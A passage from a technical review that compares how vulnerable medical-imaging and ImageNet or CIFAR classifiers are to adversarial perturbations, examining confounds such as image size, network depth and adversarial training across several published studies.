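| Dermoscopy, ResNet-50 | PGD, 20 steps | – | – | – | 0.43% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | FGSM, 1 step | 72.5% | 36.9% | 22.4% | 10.6% |
| Chest X-ray, ResNet-50 | FGSM, 1 step | – | 16.26% | – | 1.90% |
| Fundus, ResNet-50 | FGSM, 1 step | – | – | – | 1.15% |
| Dermoscopy, ResNet-50 | FGSM, 1 step | – | – | – | 29.98% |

PGD at 1/255 leaves the ImageNet ResNet-50 with 0.5% accuracy, compared with 0.43% for the dermoscopy network and zero for the other two medical networks. Under Ma and colleagues' 99% criterion, the ImageNet network also fails by 1/255. With FGSM at that budget, it does better than the fundus and chest X-ray networks but worse than the dermoscopy network, so there is no consistent ordering between ImageNet and medical networks.

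Robustness also depends on architecture. The larger Mixer keeps 7.9% accuracy at 1/255, where the ResNet-50 has almost none, but it is the weaker of the two at 0.1/255. Comparing a medical ResNet with an ImageNet Mixer would therefore produce a gap due to architecture, and which model looked more robust could depend on the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found similar instability among networks built to resist attack. When they varied the per-pixel budget, all ten of their ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the ranking.

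Among more recent studies of ImageNet networks, Scionis and colleagues tested only defended ones, for which the usual reference budget is 4/255. That budget is too large to be informative for standard networks, since every network that Benz and colleagues tested was already below 1% accuracy at 3/255. *Tight Clusters Make Specialized Experts* (2025) sets its FGSM and PGD attacks on ImageNet at 1/255, which suggests that researchers regard a change of one brightness level as a serious test for such networks.

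### The gap that remains

The two networks differ when perturbations are smaller than one brightness level (1/255). At 0.3/255, PGD reduces the ImageNet ResNet-50 to 13.7% accuracy and the two-class chest X-ray network to 0.56%. Reducing the ImageNet network to 0.56% takes a perturbation somewhere between 0.5/255 and 1/255, which is roughly two or three times as large. The original contrast implied a factor of at least eight.

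The ImageNet network may look more robust partly because it faced a weaker attack and easier images. Benz and colleagues left the step size at the default of Foolbox, the software library they used. If that was the default in Foolbox's third version, one thirtieth of the budget ε, then 20 steps could move a pixel by only two thirds of ε, while Ma and colleagues' steps add up to 2ε. The competition images Benz and colleagues used were also easier than the standard ImageNet images, on which the same ResNet-50 is only 76.1% accurate.

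A separate experiment makes it unlikely that they explain the whole gap. In *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019) attacked another ImageNet ResNet-50 on 10,000 validation images, using PGD with 200 steps. The attack failed on 50.2% of images at a perturbation limit of 0.1/255, 31.2% at 0.2/255 and 9.4% at 0.4/255. Their own attack did barely better, failing on 9.2% at 0.4/255. Lowering the limit cannot make an attack easier, so roughly a tenth of the images or more should survive at 0.3/255, well above the chest X-ray network's 0.56%.

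Zhang and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network, which resisted PGD on 15.9% of images at 1/255, a larger share than their ImageNet network resisted at the smaller perturbation of 0.4/255. A medical network will therefore look more fragile when compared with that CIFAR-10 network than with an ImageNet one, and Ma and colleagues' phrase "natural images" covers both.

Two of the remaining mismatches suggest that the true gap at 0.3/255 may be wider than the table shows. An attack on the ImageNet network could succeed by producing any of 999 wrong classes, while an attack on the chest X-ray network had only one. Also, if Ma and colleagues' budgets apply to their rescaled pixel values, their 0.3/255 was 0.15 of a brightness level, and an ImageNet ResNet-50 still classifies a large share of images correctly at that budget.

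The chest X-ray network seems more fragile than a typical ImageNet ResNet-50, but it is harder to say that medical images are the reason. The ImageNet networks learned from 1.28 million images, about 24 times as many as the chest X-ray network. Ma and colleagues also tabulate results at 0.3/255 only for chest X-rays, so it is unclear whether the same gap exists for fundus photographs and skin lesions. The gap matters little in practice, because saving an image to an ordinary file would erase a change of 0.3/255, and at one full level (1/255) the medical networks and the ImageNet ResNet-50 all fail.

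Robustness also varies widely between ImageNet classes. Benz and colleagues reported results by class for their larger vision transformer, with 50 images per class and a budget of 0.3. Under attack, the network correctly classified every image of a yellow lady's slipper orchid but misclassified every image of a screen. A two-class medical task is more like one or two of those classes than the average of all 1,000, and some everyday objects are evidently as easy to attack as a chest X-ray.

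## Do studies that attack both kinds of model the same way find a gap?

Medical and ImageNet results from different laboratories are hard to compare because the attacks may not have been equally strong. A team can avoid this problem by training and attacking both kinds of network itself. Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) did this for three cancer-imaging tasks and two non-medical ones in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, and found a large gap. But their medical images were much larger than the non-medical ones, which could explain much of the gap.

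### Three cancer tasks and two controls

Each medical network decided whether an image showed cancer. One examined lung nodules on CT scans, one examined breast lesions on mammograms, and one examined slices of brain MRI. The controls were CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. For all five tasks, Joel and colleagues fine-tuned VGG16, an older convolutional network with 16 layers, starting from parameters it had learned on ImageNet. They then attacked every network with the same version of PGD, which took 10 steps of ε/4. These are the accuracies:

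| Network | No attack | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 41.8% | 26.9% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Mammogram | 76.4% | 45.4% | 27.7% | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| Brain MRI | 93.6% | 61.4% | 24.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1% | 85.3% | 81.9% | 71.9% | 60.0% |
| MNIST | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 98.9% |

A perturbation budget of 0.004 made all three medical networks wrong on most images. That budget is about one brightness level (1/255) if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Joel and colleagues report that the same level of failure took more than 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and more than 0.07 on MNIST.

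The medical networks did even worse than the table suggests. The MRI network was wrong on 6.36% of images before the attack and right on 6.36% after it. For mammograms, both figures are 23.57% at the largest budget, and for CT they are within about a point of each other. The attack probably pushed each network away from its own answer, whether or not that answer was correct, and with only two classes, reversing a wrong answer makes it right. If so, almost all the images classified correctly at 0.004 were ones the networks had misclassified before the attack. Robust accuracy usually counts such images as failures, which would put it close to zero here.

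A follow-up on the same three tasks supports this reading. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, tested the networks on a mixture of clean images and attacked copies of the same images, using the basic iterative method at 0.004. Accuracy was 50.6% for CT, 50.2% for mammograms and 50.0% for MRI, which is what a network would score if it were right on exactly one image of each pair. (This study had no non-medical control.)

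Later authors quote the leftover accuracies as if they measured fragility. Borra and colleagues list 25.6%, 23.9% and 6.4% as evidence that medical systems are less stable than natural-image ones. The MRI network had the lowest of these figures but was the most robust of the three. It had the highest accuracy at a budget of 0.001, and its leftover accuracy was lowest only because it made the fewest mistakes before the attack. Joel and colleagues also found that reversing the most easily changed fifth of predictions took a budget of 0.0006 for MRI, 0.0003 for CT and 0.00025 for mammograms.

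### What else differed between the networks

The attack settings were the same for all five networks, but the networks differed in several other ways. The medical tasks had two classes and the controls had ten. Extra classes tend to make an untargeted attack easier, so this difference should have narrowed the gap. The medical networks also had far fewer training images. The first version of the study, *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Deep Learning Models for Oncologic Images* (2021), reports 1,140 to 2,680 for each medical network, compared with 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 network and 60,000 for the MNIST network.

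Clean accuracy is a more serious problem for two of the tasks. Joel and colleagues balanced the two classes, so guessing would score 50%, and an accuracy of 75% is only halfway between guessing and a perfect score. A network with accuracy that low probably has many images close to the boundary between its classes, where a tiny change is enough to switch its answer. Their results support this. When they removed the most easily changed fifth of the MRI images, accuracy on the rest rose from 93.6% to 98.8%, so about 85% of the network's mistakes had been in that fifth. The link was weaker for CT and mammograms, where the most easily changed fifth contained between a third and two fifths of the mistakes.

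Weak performance can't explain the MRI result, though, because the MRI network was more accurate than the CIFAR-10 network on clean images. It still failed at a perturbation limit that left the CIFAR-10 network with 72% accuracy.

The meaning of ε is also uncertain. Joel and colleagues rescaled the pixels in every dataset to a standard deviation of 1. But their supplement describes an attack that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, where the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so the two descriptions can't apply to the same numbers. If the budgets apply to the rescaled values, the real change to a pixel is ε times the original standard deviation. For CIFAR-10, that standard deviation is about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.004 would allow a change of only a fifth of a brightness level.

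The CIFAR-10 result makes this second possibility quite plausible, because 71.9% accuracy under a perturbation of one full brightness level (1/255) would be surprisingly high for a network trained only on clean images. Under attacks of the same size, Risse and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 40% accuracy and Zhang and colleagues' kept 16%.

Scaling could explain some of the gap but not all of it. The standard deviation of a set of pixel values can be at most half their range, or 0.5, which is 2.5 times the figure for CIFAR-10. The same ε would therefore allow a real change at most 2.5 times as large on a medical image as on a CIFAR-10 image. If the medical images had less contrast than CIFAR-10, scaling would make the medical networks look less fragile than they are.

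The remaining problem is that the images differed in size: the CT and MRI images were 224 pixels on each side and the mammograms 116, while the images in both controls were 32. Ma and colleagues' comparison with ImageNet did not have this problem.

Image size also affected the number of parameters in the networks. VGG16 shrinks an image to a small grid before its final layers. The grid is 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel image but a single cell for a 32-pixel one, and a bigger grid needs more connections to the next layer. The CT and MRI networks therefore had 121.7 million parameters, while a CIFAR-10 network with the same layer sizes would have had about 21 million. Joel and colleagues suggest overparameterization as one reason for the medical networks' fragility, but the high parameter count in their experiment came partly from the choice of image size.

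### Why a larger image can be easier to attack

The effect of size is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which chooses a class according to whether a weighted sum of the n pixel values is above or below zero. The largest change that an attacker can make to that sum is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} |w \cdot \delta| = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

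where w is the list of weights and δ is the perturbation. This is Goodfellow and colleagues' εmn in another form. How it grows with n depends on what happens to the weights as images get larger. Suppose that their Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, stays fixed. Then

$$\lVert w \rVert_2 \;\le\; \lVert w \rVert_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\lVert w \rVert_2$$

The lower limit applies when one pixel has all the weight, so image size makes no difference. The upper limit applies when all weights are equally large.

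A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a 224-pixel colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528, 49 times as many. If the weights are equal and have a Euclidean norm of 1, their absolute values add up to about 55 for the small image and 388 for the large one. Changing each image value by up to 1/255 can therefore shift the weighted sum by 0.22 for the small image and 1.52 for the large one. The attack is up to seven times as powerful on the large image because there are 49 times as many values to change and each weight is a seventh of the size.

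Holding the Euclidean norm fixed makes sense because of how developers usually set the starting weights. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that training usually starts from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, n. This keeps signals from growing or dying out as they pass through the layers. The average size of a weight therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the sum of the absolute weights grows as √n. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to n because they left out this shrinkage.

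Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same square-root rule holds for deep networks with any arrangement of convolutional and fully connected layers. The proof covers networks before training, when the weights are still random. It does not cover ResNets, whose extra connections break one of its assumptions.

Applying the rule to Joel and colleagues' results gives a rough idea of how much of the gap they found could be due to image size. Each medical network's budget below is the one at which its accuracy falls to 50%, assuming a linear drop between tested budgets. For CIFAR-10, the comparison uses 0.01, the lower limit they give.

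| Network | Image side | Budget for 50% accuracy | Gap from CIFAR-10 | Gap expected from size | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 224 | 0.0013 | 8 times | 7 times | 1.1 times |
| Lung CT | 224 | 0.0008 | 13 times | 7 times | 1.9 times |
| Mammogram | 116 | 0.0009 | 12 times | 3.6 times | 3.2 times |

For MRI, the medical task with the best network, size could account for nearly all of the gap. Size leaves more of the gap unexplained for CT, and the most for mammograms. The networks were only about 75% accurate on those two tasks. The square-root rule is approximate, and these networks started from ImageNet parameters instead of random ones, so the remaining gaps could be somewhat larger or smaller.

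The results also show that image size isn't the only influence. The mammogram images were about half as wide as the CT images, so by the square-root rule the mammogram network should have withstood nearly twice the budget, but the two networks failed at about the same budget. MNIST and CIFAR-10 images were the same size, but defeating the MNIST network took at least seven times the budget, a gap about as large as the one between CIFAR-10 and MRI. MNIST's handwritten digits are a poor stand-in for everyday photographs because they are mostly pure black and white and their classes lie far apart, so it is more useful to compare the medical networks with the CIFAR-10 network.

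### Does size have to matter?

A larger image isn't necessarily easier to attack. If a 32 by 32 image is enlarged to 224 by 224 by copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block, a classifier could average each block to recover the original image and classify it as before. An attacker who changes every pixel of the enlarged image by at most ε also changes the block averages by at most ε. So the smallest perturbation that changes the classification of each image stays the same, despite the 49-fold increase in pixels.

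In the linear case, averaging splits each weight into 49 equal parts. The sum of the absolute weights stays the same, but the Euclidean norm falls to a seventh. This exactly cancels the factor of seven in the earlier example, which held that norm fixed. Larger images therefore make a classifier more fragile only if it responds to differences between neighbouring pixels.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, are often cited for the opposite view, because they prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable for some kinds of data. Their theorem concerns classes of images that are spread widely through the space of all possible images. If a classifier assigns a class to no more than half of that space, then an image from the class will be misclassified, or have an adversarial example within a Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

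$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here U is the class's highest density. When U is small, this probability is close to 1 even for perturbations that are tiny compared with a typical large image. When a class is packed into a small region, U is so large that the formula guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues also note that the guarantee is much weaker when the change to each pixel is limited, as in the medical studies. They describe a class of images for which size and robustness have no fundamental link, and conclude that fragility is mainly caused by the distribution of the data, not the number of pixels.

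Simon-Gabriel and colleagues agree that image size does not make fragility inevitable, but they blame the networks rather than the data. They argue that a sharper picture should, if anything, help a classifier. To test this, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a separate network at each size, keeping the number of parameters the same and the structures very similar. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every size, but PGD fooled the networks more easily as the images got larger. The gradients that the attack exploits grew in proportion to √n, as the theory predicts for untrained networks.

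Averaging would have solved the problem here. The enlarged images contained no new information, and a network as robust as the 32-pixel one was possible in principle, but ordinary training did not produce one. Since the pictures and labels were the same throughout, the extra fragility must have come from the networks and how they learned.

The attack in this experiment was limited to 0.08% of the pixel range, or a fifth of a brightness level. That is well within the range where medical and ImageNet networks differ, so the result applies directly to the disputed comparisons. Copied pixels are artificial, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found essentially the same dependence on image size in about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, which they grouped into 12 classes and shrank to various sizes.

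Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) extended the finding to a wider range of networks in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes and attacked both standard networks and ones designed for robustness. Attacks consistently became easier as the images got larger. The study limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, so its figures can't be converted directly to the budgets used here.

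Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also measured how widely each class was spread. As resolution rose, the images of a class occupied a rapidly shrinking share of the space of possible images, whereas theorems like Shafahi and colleagues' assume the reverse. So attacks became easier under conditions where those theorems no longer guarantee that attacks exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues don't settle the cause, which may be how high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data or how the networks are designed.

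Experiments with copied pixels can't show whether the averaging argument holds for medical images, because a diagnosis may depend on fine detail. Nearly half the cases in the mammogram collection that Joel and colleagues used involve calcifications, small deposits of calcium that heavy averaging could erase. A network that has to respond to these deposits can't ignore differences between neighbouring pixels. This may make it fragile for a reason related to medicine, but comparing 116-pixel mammograms with 32-pixel photographs can't separate that from the effect of image size.

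### What adversarial training changed

The dependence on size weakened when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained their networks on images attacked with PGD. With strong enough training, it almost disappeared, although accuracy on clean images began to fall at about that point. The networks behaved as if they had first shrunk the enlarged images back to 32 pixels.

Joel and colleagues tried adversarial training too, using batches in which half the images were clean and half had been through a seven-step PGD attack. This greatly improved accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.002:

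| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 26.9% | 67.7% | 40.8 |
| Mammogram | 27.7% | 63.4% | 35.7 |
| Brain MRI | 24.3% | 87.2% | 62.9 |

(The text of the study gives larger gains of 42.9 points for CT and 73.2 for MRI, which don't match the accuracies beside them.)

After adversarial training, the MRI network was more accurate under this attack than the standard CIFAR-10 network, which kept 81.9%. The MRI images were still 224 pixels wide and still showed brains, so neither feature makes failure at 0.002 inevitable. The comparison is uneven, though, because only the MRI network had trained on attacked images. Joel and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially, but with a budget of 0.02, between five and ten times what they used for the medical networks. We therefore can't tell from the adversarially trained networks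 how large the gap would be if both sides had the same defence.

### Other ways to compare the two

The most obvious improvement on Joel and colleagues' experiment would be a control with larger photographs. Benz and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-50, which also took 224-pixel images, lost almost all its accuracy at 1/255 (about 0.004). If Joel and colleagues' budgets refer to ordinary pixel values, an ImageNet control would probably have lost most of its accuracy at 0.004, as the medical networks did, and the large gap at that budget would have disappeared. A smaller gap might well have remained at 0.001.

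Another approach is to attack a single network on both kinds of image. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the internet, can classify an image by choosing the text label that fits it best. It needs no fine-tuning for a new task, so its parameters are the same whether it is classifying a dog or a tissue sample. The comparison therefore involves no difference in architecture or training, though CLIP's training data may have included far fewer medical images than non-medical ones.

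*Robust CLIP* (2024) tests defences on 13 datasets of this kind. One is PCAM, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue in which the network has to recognize cancer, and the other 12 include photographs of pets, cars and flowers. But three features of the protocol affect a comparison between medical and other images. One of the attacks works only with more than two classes, so the test on PCAM is weaker than on the rest. The attacks also alter PCAM images at 224 pixels per side but CIFAR-10 images at their original 32. Finally, the smallest budget is 2/255, at which most networks without a defence have little accuracy left to compare.

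The same floor effect appears in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), which also tests on PCAM. Under attack, the accuracy of undefended CLIP on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.1% to 0.9%. No medical dataset could score noticeably lower, so a comparison with CIFAR-10 could not reveal a medical disadvantage. On STL-10, another set of everyday photographs in ten classes, the same network kept 12.2% accuracy under the same attack. A study with a single natural-image control could therefore find a large or small medical gap depending on which photographs it used.

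A stronger design trains the same architecture on several datasets of each kind, with every image at the same size. In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) matched image sizes and still found that medical networks were substantially more vulnerable. They link this to how similar medical images with different labels can be.

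## Are medical networks too large for their tasks?

Konz and Mazurowski look for the cause of fragility in the images, while Ma and colleagues attribute it mostly to the networks, which they consider too large for medical tasks. If Ma and colleagues are right, a smaller network trained on the same medical images should be harder to fool.

### How a large network could end up fragile

The argument starts from the claim that telling a collapsed lung from a normal one is simple compared with sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. A ResNet-50 has about 24 million parameters, enough to fit far more complicated patterns than the task requires. Standard training adjusts the network to put the training images on the correct side of its decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible images where its answer changes. It does not prevent a network with excess capacity from learning a boundary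 with needless folds. Where a fold passes close to an image, a tiny perturbation is enough to move the image across the boundary.

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical tasks did not need a network as deep as ResNet-50 because plots of its intermediate features looked simple for medical images and complex for everyday photographs. Each plot showed the output of one intermediate layer, averaged over all of its channels, each of which maps where one pattern appears in the image. But an average over hundreds of maps can look simple even when the individual maps are not, and a plot's appearance is a poor guide to how many parameters a task needs. More importantly, Ma and colleagues never varied the size of their networks, so they could not observe its effect.

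They cite Mądry and colleagues for the claim that an oversized network leads to a sharp input loss surface, but Mądry and colleagues argue something close to the opposite. Their example uses two groups of dots that a straight line can separate. Around each dot they draw a square containing every perturbation the attacker may use. The straight line cuts through some of the squares, and a boundary that avoids them all has to bend. A robust boundary can therefore be more complicated than a merely accurate one, and a network may need extra capacity to produce it. Bends can bring a boundary closer to the images or keep it away from them, depending on how the network was trained.

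Ma and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether spare parameters are the main cause of fragility. Their networks had about 310 parameters per training image for fundus photographs, 440 for chest X-rays and 1,300 for skin lesions. Under FGSM at 1/255, the skin-lesion network was the hardest to fool, with 30% accuracy compared with 1% to 2% for the other two. It should have been the easiest if spare parameters were the main cause. FGSM is a weak attack, and the number of training images is only a rough guide to how complex a task is, but the result counts against the theory.

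### Can small networks make the same diagnoses?

There is good evidence that medical tasks don't need networks as large as a ResNet-50. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks of several sizes on about 250,000 fundus photographs. Two were standard ImageNet designs, and the other four were plain convolutional networks with only four or five layers, from a family they called CBR. The table shows how well each network detected diabetic retinopathy when trained from random parameters, and how often its five best guesses on ImageNet included the correct label.

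| Network | Parameters | AUC, retinopathy | ImageNet, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 96.4% | 92.0% |
| Inception v3 | 22.9 million | 96.6% | 93.9% |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 million | 95.8% | 75.1% |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 million | 95.7% | 67.6% |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 million | 95.8% | 73.5% |

CBR-Tiny has less than a twentieth of ResNet-50's parameters. It scored more than 18 points lower than ResNet-50 on ImageNet but only 0.6 points lower on retinopathy. On chest X-rays with five possible findings, the small networks also did about as well as ResNet-50.

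Raghu and colleagues also measured how much training changed each network's weights. The lowest layers of ResNet-50 changed much less than those of the small networks, even when training started from random values. They take this as a sign that ResNet-50 has more parameters than the task can use. However, they did not attack any of the networks, and a network with more parameters than it can use isn't necessarily fragile.

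### Five networks under attack

In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) trained CBR-LargeT and four ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on three medical tasks. The first was detecting pneumonia in 5,863 chest X-rays, and the second was detecting melanoma in about 17,800 dermoscopy images. The third was classifying 84,495 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section, as normal or as one of three kinds of retinal damage.

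They trained each network ten times on different random splits of the data, then attacked about 150 test images per class. Both attacks aimed at the class that the network considered least likely. PGD took 20 steps of ε/10, the same schedule as Ma and colleagues'. These are the average accuracies:

| Task and attack | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
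| Chest X-ray, no attack | 96.4% | 97.4% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Chest X-ray, FGSM, ε = 1 | 88.8% | 24.6% | 15.1% | 5.8% | 9.4% |
| Chest X-ray, PGD, ε = 1 | 88.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Dermoscopy, no attack | 96.4% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Dermoscopy, FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 92.8% | 66.3% | 49.4% | 53.2% | 49.1% |
| Dermoscopy, PGD, ε = 0.1 | 92.6% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
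| OCT, no attack | 96.3% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| OCT, FGSM, ε = 2 | 88.6% | 63.9% | 63.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| OCT, PGD, ε = 2 | 78.4% | 55.9% | 35.2% | 38.0% | 36.1% |

CBR-LargeT does far better than the other networks on all three tasks, and on chest X-rays it is hardly affected by an attack that defeats ResNet-50 almost completely. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that more complex networks are less robust. They advise hospitals that lack the means to defend a network to choose the smallest one that performs adequately.

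The ResNets fit that conclusion less well. Under PGD, ResNet-8 is the most robust of the four on every task, but the other three follow no consistent order. On dermoscopy images, accuracy under PGD rises slightly as depth increases from 20 to 32 to 50 layers. On OCT scans, ResNet-50 is the most robust of the four under FGSM. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The standard deviation for ResNet-50 under PGD was 15 points on dermoscopy and 12 on OCT. Overall, one five-layer network has a large advantage and ResNet-8 has a smaller one, but there is no steady trend among the deeper networks.

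For each task in the table, Rodriguez and colleagues chose the ε that gave the widest gap between the most and least robust networks, so the gaps at other budgets are smaller. Each of the four ResNets also has the same clean accuracy on dermoscopy as on OCT, to two decimal places. Four such matches between unrelated datasets are very unlikely, so one row is probably a copying error.

Rodriguez and colleagues never state the unit of ε. They rescaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1 but tried values of ε from 0.01 to 10. On that scale, an ε of 1 would let the attacker turn any image into any other, and no network could stay 88% accurate. Their ε is almost certainly measured in brightness levels, which would also match their adversarial training budgets, given as fractions of 255.

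If so, CBR-LargeT was 88% accurate on chest X-rays at a budget of 1/255 with no defence, while Benz and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-50 was 0.5% accurate at the same budget. That would make a medical network much harder to fool than an ordinary ImageNet one, which is surprising enough that other explanations deserve a close look.

### Is size the cause?

CBR-LargeT has the fewest layers of the five networks but may not have the fewest parameters. Rodriguez and colleagues give no parameter counts, but the design they describe matches Raghu and colleagues' CBR-LargeT, which has 8.5 million parameters. It has that many despite its few layers because every layer uses large filters of 7 by 7 pixels and the number of filters doubles from one layer to the next.

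The sizes of the smaller ResNets are harder to determine. In *Toward Security and Privacy Enhanced Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral dissertation that extends the study, Rodriguez (2023) explains that these networks were made by removing layers from an ImageNet ResNet-50. That network has 16 three-layer blocks plus a first and a last layer, so an eight-layer version would have room for two blocks. Blocks near the output are much larger than those near the input, so ResNet-8 could have anything from under half a million parameters to several million, depending on which two remained. CBR-LargeT could therefore be more than ten times as large as ResNet-8, and it was still far more robust.

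Depth fits the results better than parameter count does, but the networks also differ in other ways. ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. CBR-LargeT has none, and it shrinks the image after every layer. Any of these differences could affect robustness. Comparing networks from a single family would be a cleaner test. Raghu and colleagues' CBR networks would suit it well because they range from 1.1 to 8.5 million parameters and all detect retinopathy about equally well.

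The starting parameters may also matter. Ma and colleagues started from ImageNet parameters, while Rodriguez and colleagues started from random values, citing Raghu and colleagues' finding that ImageNet pretraining barely improves performance. But that finding comes from datasets of around 200,000 images. When Raghu and colleagues trained on only 5,000 fundus photographs, pretraining raised the AUC of ResNet-50 from 92.2%, below CBR-LargeT's 93.6%, to 94.6%, slightly above it. The chest X-ray task had fewer than 6,000 images in all, so starting from random values may have put the larger networks at a disadvantage. This didn't show in their accuracy on clean images, but it could have left those images closer to the decision boundary.

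Another possibility is that the attack failed on CBR-LargeT because the network's gradients were too weak to follow. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* reports that widening a network made it resist gradient attacks better, apparently because its gradients shrank. Carlini and Wagner's attack showed that the wider networks were actually more vulnerable. This effect makes larger networks look more robust, so it would have favoured ResNet-50 over CBR-LargeT and can't explain Rodriguez and colleagues' result.

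Gradients can also vanish when a network is extremely confident in the correct answer. This is less likely when the attack targets a chosen wrong class, because the loss for that class stays steep as long as the network assigns it a low probability. PGD also did at least as well as FGSM on CBR-LargeT in all three tasks, as expected if the gradients are useful. But Rodriguez and colleagues used only these two attacks. Running Carlini and Wagner's attack, or trying perturbations computed on the ResNets, would be a quick way to check whether 88% is close to the true figure.

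They offer two kinds of picture as evidence for the mechanism. For the first, they took the features from each network's last layer, flattened them into two dimensions with t-SNE, and trained a second, simpler classifier on the flattened points. In the resulting maps, ResNet-50's images cluster more tightly around the boundary than CBR-LargeT's. But t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours much better than it preserves distances, and the boundary in the map belongs to the second classifier, so the map can't show how much an image's pixels would have to change to cross the network's own boundary. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that flattening the features loses information.

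The other pictures are saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's answer. CBR-LargeT's maps concentrated on the diseased area, while ResNet-50's were scattered. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that CBR-LargeT, the smaller network, had learned more robust features. After adversarial training, however, ResNet-50 had more concentrated maps than ResNet-8 on all three tasks, yet ResNet-8 was still more robust on chest X-rays and dermoscopy. Concentrated maps are therefore an unreliable sign of robustness.

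### What happened after adversarial training

Rodriguez and colleagues continued training the four ResNets on images attacked with PGD, but not CBR-LargeT. Each cell below gives accuracy without an attack and then under PGD:

| Task | Training ε | Test ε | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 3 | 10 | 94.0%, 82.1% | 88.3%, 74.1% | 84.9%, 73.0% | 89.9%, 61.1% |
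| Dermoscopy | 1 | 1 | 88.1%, 82.4% | 89.6%, 74.5% | 88.0%, 80.0% | 89.6%, 74.9% |
| OCT | 10 | 4 | 78.1%, 47.3% | 71.0%, 62.6% | 62.8%, 57.1% | 88.7%, 68.0% |

ResNet-8 is the most robust network on chest X-rays and dermoscopy but the least robust on OCT, where ResNet-50 is the most robust. Rodriguez and colleagues propose that the network with the highest clean accuracy will usually be the most robust, and that when clean accuracies are similar, the smallest network will be. The table shows several exceptions to this. On OCT, ResNet-8 is more accurate than ResNet-20 on clean images but 15 points less accurate under attack. On chest X-rays, ResNet-50 has the second-highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy.

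The reversal on OCT is roughly what we would expect from Mądry and colleagues' work. When they trained small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although standard training had produced accurate classifiers of the same size. Larger networks fit the attacked images better. OCT had the most classes and the largest training budget of the three medical tasks, so it probably needed the most capacity. *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) also found that, among adversarially trained ResNets with 20 to 56 layers, larger networks were more robust.

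Rodriguez and colleagues used fairly weak attacks in their adversarial training. The attacks took seven steps of ε/10 for chest X-rays and five for the other tasks, so the steps added up to only 0.7ε or 0.5ε. The table also gives one figure per network with no standard deviation, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

The standard ResNet-50 had less than 1% accuracy on chest X-rays at ε = 1, but the adversarially trained one, with the same number of layers and parameters, had 61% at ε = 10. This difference is too large to be an accident of training. A network of that size can withstand at least ten times the perturbation on these images, so its size alone doesn't make it fragile. At most, size makes standard training more likely to produce a fragile network.

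### One perturbation for every image

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) found in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* that architecture made little difference to the fooling rate, the share of test images whose predicted class changed under attack. They fine-tuned seven kinds of ImageNet network to classify skin lesions, OCT scans and chest X-rays, then attacked them with a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to every image.

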